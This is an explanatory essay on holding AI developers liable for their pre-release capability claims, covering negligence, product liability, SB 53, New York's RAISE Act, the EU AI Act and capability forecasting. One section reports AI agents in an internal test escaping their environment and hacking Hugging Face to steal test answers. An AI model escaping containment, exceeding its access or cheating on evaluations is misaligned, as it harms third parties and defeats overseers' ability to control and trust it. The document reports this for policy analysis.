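# Holding AI developers liable on the basis of their own pre-release capability claims

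## What it means to hold a developer to its claims

AI developers usually publish a system card (or model card) with each model release. In it they report their tests, the model's limits and the safeguards around it, and often explain what the model is for. A capability claim is a developer's statement of what a model can do, cannot do or probably can do, and how reliably. If the model later injures someone, that person may want to hold the developer to its claims. These claims matter most when the developer argues in its defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

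The parties in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit over ChatGPT, took opposite sides of that argument. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued, arguing that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI answered that the causes might include "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*.

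OpenAI was describing the user's conduct there, not the model's. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for cases in which a developer answered a complaint about a model's dangerous misbehaviour by pleading that it was impossible to predict, and found none. Developers instead plead that they took reasonable precautions. In *Raine*, OpenAI supported that plea with its own pre-release testing, citing its published safety scorecard. So developers already cite their own statements about a model in court when those statements help them.

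### Negligence

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully injures them. In the United States it is mostly state law made by judges, and its most general form is negligence, the law of carelessness. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. Several of these elements involve foreseeability. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, even if the defendant did not.

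Suppose a company sells pharmacies a chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses, and never tests it on doses for children. A father follows a wrong answer and his daughter falls ill.

The company owes the daughter a duty of care if its conduct created a foreseeable risk to people like her. Parents ask pharmacists about children's medicine every day, so duty is easy to show.

Breach means that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If testing children's doses costs $50,000 and would remove a 1% chance of $20 million in injuries, the expected loss is $200,000, so the company should have tested. Juries rarely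 calculate like this, but the formula shows that foreseeability affects breach through P.

Factual cause depends on what would have happened had the developer acted differently. If the tests would have missed the error, the failure to test did not cause the illness, however foreseeable the illness was.

Proximate cause excludes harms too remote from the carelessness. An overdose is not too remote, because skipping the tests was careless precisely because it risked one. But the company would not be liable if a shelf fell on the father while he read the answer. Choi notes that only the general nature of the harm needs to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happened, so the company gains little by showing that it could not have predicted this particular wrong answer. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument when a third party has retrained its model and the model's behaviour has changed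 substantially.

Harm from other people's misuse is a harder case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts now tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, and otherwise may let the case proceed. It also calls foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", because judges sometimes deem an injury unforeseeable when liability for it seems unfair. A forecast the developer wrote before the harm would give judges less room to do so.

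### Product defects

Product liability is a separate body of law for those who sell or distribute defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, meaning that the injured person need not prove carelessness, but that is only partly accurate. There are three kinds of defect, and a ladder can illustrate each:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as one cracked rung in a batch of sound ladders. The maker is liable even if it took every care and could not have foreseen the crack.
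- A design defect affects every unit. The feet are too narrow, the ladder tips on ordinary floors, and wider feet would have cost little. Under the risk-utility test, courts compare the foreseeable risks of the design with those of a reasonable alternative. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that the maker knew or should have known. An aluminium ladder conducts electricity, and the maker says nothing about power lines.

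Ramakrishnan points out that the risk-utility test and the law on warnings are close to negligence in substance. Plaintiffs are also more likely to sue an AI developer on these grounds, since users of the same model receive the same trained system and rarely a faulty copy. Foreseeability will therefore remain in dispute in most AI product cases. A developer's capability claims can also matter under the consumer-expectations test, because what it says about a model helps shape what people expect.

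### Whether an AI system is a product

All of this assumes that an AI system counts as a product, which US courts have not settled. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbot characters on the Character A.I. app, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service. Garcia objected to what the characters had said, and also to the app's design, because it did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. The court held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it.

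The court's ruling on duty bears more directly on capability claims. It found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care because, by her account, the defendants knew the risks and released the app anyway. The allegations it cited include concerns that Google employees had raised about LaMDA, an earlier language model that the app's founders had worked on at Google. The employees feared that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The court thus counted what insiders said before release towards foresight, but only at a stage when it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

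*Garcia* settled before trial, and lawyers interpret it differently. Ramakrishnan treats it as a holding that such chatbots are products. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open when the case ended. The court's wording falls between these readings, since it treated the app as a product for some claims but not for others.

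Later cases have not cleared this up. In February 2026 a California judge ordered that the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) be coordinated in the California Superior Court. There are twelve, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). As of early 2026, the *Raine* court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued in May 2026 that product liability does not suit chatbots' changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

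Plaintiffs can win even if the law doesn't treat a technology as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog recounts in *The platform is the product*. Negligence can also cover cases that product liability excludes. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability applies only to products that someone sells or distributes, which leaves out a model that its developer uses internally or that a thief steals. A rule about capability claims would therefore be of limited use if it applied only in product liability cases.

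### Promise, evidence and limit

A capability claim can affect a developer's liability in three ways, and discussions of the subject easily run them together.

A developer's claim can be treated as a promise, making the developer liable if the claim was false and the falsehood led to harm. State governments are pursuing a version of this under consumer-protection law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits alleging, among other things, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

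A plaintiff can use a developer's claim, even a true one, as evidence that the developer foresaw the harm or should have. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when AI companies acknowledge that people could seriously misuse their models, those companies make it harder to call such misuse unforeseeable.

A developer's claim can also limit its liability if the claim excludes some uses or harms from what the developer answers for. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Raine*, pointing to usage policies that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, as PC Gamer reported in *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

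The promise effect and the evidence effect work in opposite directions. A developer that warns of a risk is hard to accuse of having promised safety, but it has put in writing that it foresaw the risk. Ramakrishnan describes the mixed incentive this creates. A company that investigates and discloses risks can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence of causation and of knowledge, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that says nothing can still be liable, because foreseeability is judged objectively, by what it should have known. But a plaintiff will usually find it easier to quote a warning than to show what a reasonable developer would have realised.

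The limiting effect has a similar weakness, because a company that forbids a particular misuse shows that it has thought of that misuse. OpenAI's policy on self-harm may help it argue that Raine broke the rules, but it also makes it awkward for OpenAI to call the use unforeseeable.

### An imaginary system card

Real system cards are long and their wording varies, so a made-up one is easier to reason about. Imagine a developer that releases a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little step-by-step direction. Its card contains three statements:

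- Statement A: the agent is for maintaining a customer's own software under supervision.
- Statement B: the agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.
- Statement C: the developer sees a 5% chance that, within a year, users will find that the agent can break into a well-defended network unaided.

Statement A is an intended-use statement, and the developer would mostly want to use it to limit its liability. If a customer lets the agent run unsupervised overnight and it deletes a database, the developer will say it did not offer the agent for that use. But the statement may also be a promise that the agent is fit for supervised maintenance.

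Statement B looks most like an ordinary promise about a product. If the true rate is 1 in 500, the claim is false, and a customer who relied on it and lost data has a straightforward complaint. But one lost database proves very little. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a customer who runs 10,000 independent tasks has about a 63% chance of at least one loss (1 − 0.9999^10,000), so many such customers would lose data even if the developer had been almost exactly right. The statement is also evidence, because in it the developer admits that the agent sometimes destroys data, and a plaintiff can ask why the developer did not build in a confirmation step or a backup.

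Statement C is a forecast that is nearly impossible to falsify with one event. If users discover the ability within the year, the developer can reply that things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The promise effect is therefore weak, but the evidence effect is strong, because the developer has named the kind of harm and attached a number to it. That number gives a court a starting point for P in Hand's formula, but only a starting point, because it is the chance that users discover the ability, not the chance that someone then uses it to do damage.

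Suppose a criminal uses the agent to break into a hospital's network. The developer cites statement A, since attacking a hospital is not maintenance of the customer's own software. The hospital cites statement C. It never bought the agent, never agreed to any terms and probably never saw the card, so it would struggle to claim that the developer broke a promise to it, but it also never accepted a limit. A court would have to decide whether a developer can exclude a use in one sentence when it has forecast the underlying ability in another.

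### Which parts already exist in law

The promise effect rests on the old law of express warranty (a seller's statement of fact or promise that the product must match), misrepresentation and consumer protection. How well these apply to a system card is less certain. The evidence effect requires no new doctrine, because plaintiffs in negligence cases routinely use defendants' own statements against them. The limiting effect exists only in part. Warnings can defeat some claims by people who knew the risk, but developers have no general power to disclaim liability to strangers.

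California law now bars defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46), and some states require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

The full scheme would combine the three effects in one rule. A developer's claims at release would determine which harms it could not later call unforeseeable, and the rule would protect honest forecasts enough that developers kept making them. The idea is still being examined, and none of the courts in the cases above has adopted it.

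The nearest published proposals work differently. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour alone. He also wants government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks, because he doubts that liability alone will make them do so. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers who comply with third-party standards. A developer would earn this safe harbour, a rule that protects those who meet stated conditions, by meeting the standards rather than by making accurate claims about its model.

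## What developers must state before release

Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, but the law now requires some of what the largest developers publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most powerful models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's version takes effect in 2027, and the European Union has its own documentation requirements. Injured people might use the statements required by these three laws in court, but none of the laws gives them a right to sue over a false statement.

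### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

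Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes a death like Adam Raine's and a wrong dose from a pharmacy's chatbot.

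A developer that reports a catastrophic risk under SB 53 has described that risk, in the law's own terms, as foreseeable. If later sued, it would have trouble telling a jury that nobody could have foreseen the risk, though it could argue that "foreseeable" means something different in tort law. A developer that finds no catastrophic risk in its model makes no such admission.

### The framework and the release report

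Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors, protects the model from theft and handles incidents. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

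California lets developers set their own thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But the law does require developers to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework is therefore like a promise that only the state can enforce.

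The release report is closer to an ordinary system card, and a developer may publish it as part of one. Every frontier developer must issue a report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basics such as the release date and supported languages, as well as the model's "intended uses" and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so listing the intended uses as "writing, research and coding" would probably meet the requirement.

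Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They don't have to publish the tests themselves.

These duties begin only when a developer makes the model available to somebody other than an outside evaluator. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends confidential summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

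### False statements, honest mistakes and redactions

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers, whatever their size, to make materially untrue or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. On its face, the ban covers press releases and interviews as well as the release report.

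The rule doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The Assembly committee lists this exception among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Suppose a company spends one afternoon asking its model simple questions, then sincerely reports that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The company acted in good faith, but if its competitors routinely spend weeks on such tests, its statement was probably not reasonable. Judging whether a statement was reasonable resembles the test for breach in negligence.

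SB 53's exception protects developers who make honest mistakes, as any scheme based on developers' claims would have to, but the law is less useful against developers who stay silent. A developer must summarise the assessments its framework requires, but it writes that framework itself, and it can avoid making a false statement about an ability the framework doesn't cover by never testing for it.

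The developer of the imaginary coding agent must publish something like statement A, the intended use, but not statement B, the rate at which the agent destroys data. The ban on false statements would not cover that rate either, because one customer's lost files are not a catastrophe. Statement C, the 5% chance that users will discover that the agent can break into well-defended networks, is closer to the risks the law addresses. But even a large developer only has to summarise its assessment and the result, so it could write "we consider this risk low" instead of giving the card's figure.

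SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The retention requirement could help plaintiffs, because each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and a developer required to keep the full text could not easily claim that it no longer had it.

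### Who enforces it

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty section names only large developers, although part of the ban on false statements also applies to smaller ones.

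False statements are even harder to catch. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

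Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes too fast for legislators to set detailed rules now, so a law should first require companies, which have most of the expertise, to produce evidence about risks, and give government the power to check it. They also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Until it does, a published risk summary mainly shows what the developer was willing to say.

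### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

The hearing at which Bauer-Kahan spoke concerned an incident that was not reportable under SB 53. During an internal test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack. A state official told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

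On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* lists two main requests. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

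The first change would have affected how courts judge what developers say at release, though neither change concerns the statements themselves. A developer required to monitor its models during training would have records of what it had seen by the time it wrote the system card, and a plaintiff could compare those records with the card. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, also saw a commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the extra costs could protect established companies from new competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary.

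The request seems to have come too late. The legislative session ended ten days later, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) includes no amendment to SB 53 among its main points. Legislators did pass two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, with OpenAI's support. SB 813 was once expected to shield developers who met third-party standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes the signed version as setting criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and mentions no shield. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. The audits examine a company's internal controls for complying with state law, so they may show that a developer followed its testing procedure but not that its claims were true.

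### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Its disclosure duties, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*, now match California's almost word for word, including the duty to state intended uses, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception. New York differs slightly in requiring a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk topic in its framework, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

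The penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The March amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also gives a new state office the power to make rules, and under the New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, that office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make developers state their claims more precisely, without a new law.

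### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires less publicity but more detail. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which in the terms used here are developers, and it creates two sets of documents:

- Technical documentation for regulators covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, along with the tasks it is meant to perform and the kinds of system into which it can be built. Annex XI lists the contents. The developer must keep this up to date and hand it over when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks.
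- Documentation for deployers who build the model into their own products must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents.

Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the two sets of documents unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

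The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It includes a standard documentation form. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, developers who sign the safety chapter also send the AI Office a report that describes the model's capabilities and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

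Under the Act's timetable, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission misleading information in response to a request.

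The second set of documents should be useful for holding a developer to its claims. A deployer that receives a written account of a model's limitations can point to a specific statement that the developer addressed to it and that it relied on when building its product. The deployer's own customers may never see that account.

### What injured people can do with these statements

The New York State Senate's *Violations* rules out any private right of action, so individuals cannot sue over a violation. Only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the AI Act provides fines but no compensation. Late amendments to the New York and California bills removed liability provisions and financial remedies that the bills' sponsors had proposed, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

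People can still sue under other laws. New York's Act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies (New York State Senate, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*), so a plaintiff in a negligence case could quote a RAISE report just as they could a voluntary system card. But large developers also remain free under the Act to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. These laws therefore add to the evidence available in a lawsuit but leave the rules of liability mostly unchanged.

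All three are also weak on the ordinary harms that have led to most litigation so far. Neither state requires a developer to say how often its model gives dangerous medical advice or how it responds to a suicidal teenager. A European developer may have to record relevant test results, but it gives them to regulators and deployers, so an injured person may be unable to see them.

### When a developer's statements disagree

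Developers also make claims in advertisements, terms of use, statements to investors and executives' social media posts. These have different readers and often different messages. An advertisement might show the coding agent working overnight while its owner sleeps, and the chief executive might post that it is better than any human engineer. The system card might recommend constant supervision, and the terms of use might disclaim all responsibility for lost data.

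Which of a developer's statements should be treated as authoritative depends on what someone wants to use the claim for. Specialists write the system card, and it has the most detail, but relying on it alone would reward a developer for boasting to customers while leaving its warnings in a document they don't read.

When a customer tries to enforce a promise, the claims that matter most are those that reached the customer. Someone who bought an AI agent because of an advertisement should be able to hold the developer to at least the definite factual claims in it.

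A statement can be evidence that a developer foresaw a risk, whoever its audience was. A warning to investors that the agent might destroy customers' data shows that the company knew of the risk, even if no customer read it. How much a statement counts as evidence depends on whether the speaker was in a position to know. An engineer's test report should count for more than an executive's enthusiastic post, though a post about a test result could be important.

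The limits a developer states deserve the most suspicion. A developer whose terms of use tell customers to supervise the agent should not be able to rely on those terms if its advertising says supervision is unnecessary. The AI Act takes a similar approach, since its definition of an AI system's intended purpose covers promotional material as well as instructions and technical documentation.

A simple rule with much the same results would hold developers liable for at least the claims in their system cards. Their other public statements could add to that liability but not reduce it. The drawback is that lawyers would start vetting every post, and the public would learn less from people who know the models well.

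### What makes a claim testable

Deciding which statement counts doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether it was true. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported OpenAI's claim that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached a safety threshold that could make it "capable of autonomously executing sophisticated cyberattacks". OpenAI's safety framework defines its thresholds at more length, but many people will have seen the claim in roughly this form. It would be hard to prove wrong, because "could" is consistent with any result and nobody has said what makes an attack sophisticated.

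A testable claim has seven parts, and a developer that leaves one out gives itself room to escape:

- **Task:** what the model does, in enough detail that two people would agree on whether it had succeeded.
- **Model version:** which model the claim covers, since developers update models under the same name.
- **Elicitation:** the prompts, tools, computing time and further training used to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and the right software.
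- **Measure:** what the tester counts, such as the share of attempts that succeed or the hours of human help required.
- **Threshold:** the score at which the claim becomes true.
- **Confidence:** how likely the developer thinks it is that the model will reach that score.
- **Period:** the dates between which the claim applies and someone can check it.

The Astra claim might become, with invented figures, "We see a 70% chance that the 1 August version of Astra will take over at least 6 of 20 company-style test networks without human help when an outside evaluator tests it before 1 March 2027. Astra will have standard hacking tools and $2,000 of computing for each attempt."

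The 70% and the 6 in 20 are easy to confuse. The 6 in 20 is a level of ability, and the 70% is the developer's confidence that the model has it. A developer could be 99% sure that its model succeeds 6 times in 20.

Even in this version, luck can affect the result. If the model's true success rate on such networks were only 20%, it would take over six or more of the 20 about one time in five. A larger test would reduce that problem but cost more. Success on a test network also doesn't prove that the model could break into a real hospital, where people may notice the attack and respond. A detailed statement of what a model can attack might help criminals, so a developer might want to redact the public version and give the full one to a regulator.

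No developer could write a capability claim for everything a general-purpose model does, so it makes more sense to require claims about the few abilities that could cause serious harm and the uses the developer promotes.

### The dispute over perplexity

A claim can have all seven parts and still rest on the wrong measure. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure that AI companies could use to set common limits on their models (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

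To calculate it, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, multiplies these together, and adjusts for the length of the text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would also be 4 if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

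On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", with perplexity as the suggested measure. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

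Perplexity has three advantages for this purpose. It gives a single number, a tester can calculate it without judging whether an answer is good, and the result doesn't depend on finding clever prompts. Companies would still have to agree on which text to use and, because their models divide text into tokens differently, on how to count its length.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company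 could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous.

Kaplan's objection is even stronger when the purpose is liability. A developer could state its model's perplexity precisely, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities could check it. But the hospital whose network a criminal attacked with the coding agent would learn almost nothing from that number, because it needed to know whether the agent could break in. Perplexity might be useful for pacing development across the industry, where a rough measure of general ability could be enough. A claim meant to settle what a developer should have foreseen has to be about something close to the harm itself, and SB 53 lets the developer choose what to measure.

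## How well capabilities can be predicted before release

It would be unfair to bind developers to forecasts that nobody could make well. Up to a year ahead, researchers can usually predict the best models' average score on an established test to within 10 or 20 percentage points. They are much worse at predicting when a model will gain an ability, which tasks it will fail and how often it will do something rare.

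Most of this research is about predicting the capabilities of models that nobody has trained yet. A developer writing a system card has the finished model and can measure its average scores, but the developer still has to predict what the model will do across millions of uses and with tools that other people have yet to build.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

Before training a large model, developers train small ones in the same way and study how performance changes with computing power. The formulas that describe these trends are called scaling laws. The best established one concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is the logarithm of perplexity. As the computing used in training (C) grows, loss falls smoothly:

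L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is the error that remains however much computing the developer uses.

Loss doesn't show whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast that more practical skill. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI trained models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing and fitted this formula to their results:

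−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

In an invented example, a model with 1/100,000 of GPT-4's computing scores 3.0 on the left-hand side, which means a typical pass rate of 5% (e^−3). A model with 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing scores 1.5, or 22%, so a hundredfold increase in computing halves the score. GPT-4 has 1,000 times the computing of the second model, which is one and a half hundredfold steps, so its forecast score is 1.5 ÷ 2^1.5 ≈ 0.53, a typical pass rate of 59%.

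OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, and OpenAI made no forecast for the 15 hardest problems. This is a serious gap for liability, because the most dangerous abilities may be ones that small models never show. OpenAI said it hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become "a common goal in the field".

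### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge like this, developers have a good excuse for not foreseeing them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the abruptness may come from how ability is measured. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores jump while finer measures of the same models change smoothly. Suppose breaking into a network takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the break-in goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who recorded only completed break-ins would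 see the ability appear suddenly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues disagreed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted performance against loss and found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until loss fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures. They also argued that some continuous measures are misleading. On a multiple-choice test, a model can improve its score by spreading its probabilities differently over the options, without learning anything about which option is correct.

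The two accounts have different consequences for liability. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer can predict the danger by measuring the separate steps of a break-in, and one that counts only completed break-ins has chosen not to collect that evidence. If Du and colleagues are right, a developer cannot know where the threshold lies until some model has crossed it, so the first developer whose model crosses it has a much better excuse than the second.

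Performance on individual tasks often changes irregularly as models scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, was too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on the experimental setup. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's.

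*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that careful choice of measure removes some but not all of this irregularity. It also reports that loss corresponds well to capability as long as the training data stays the same. A developer comparing its own series of models may therefore be able to predict more than an outsider can.

### General ability and task length

A second method relies on the fact that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

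Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast test scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line that predicts the best models' general rating from their release date. The rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the rating into a score on a particular test. They checked the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models in all. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date. Some checks looked only two months ahead.

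General ability is a poorer guide to how safely a model behaves. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety tests and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation. A developer can't assume that a more capable coding agent is less likely to delete files.

The third method tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It forecast that AI would complete month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as 2027 if the faster recent trend continued.

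### How far off the forecasts were

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for the start of 2026. In a separate survey, 421 people predicted AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the survey's median answers with what happened. Its figures can also be used to check the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues.

| Test | Best score at time of survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
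|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
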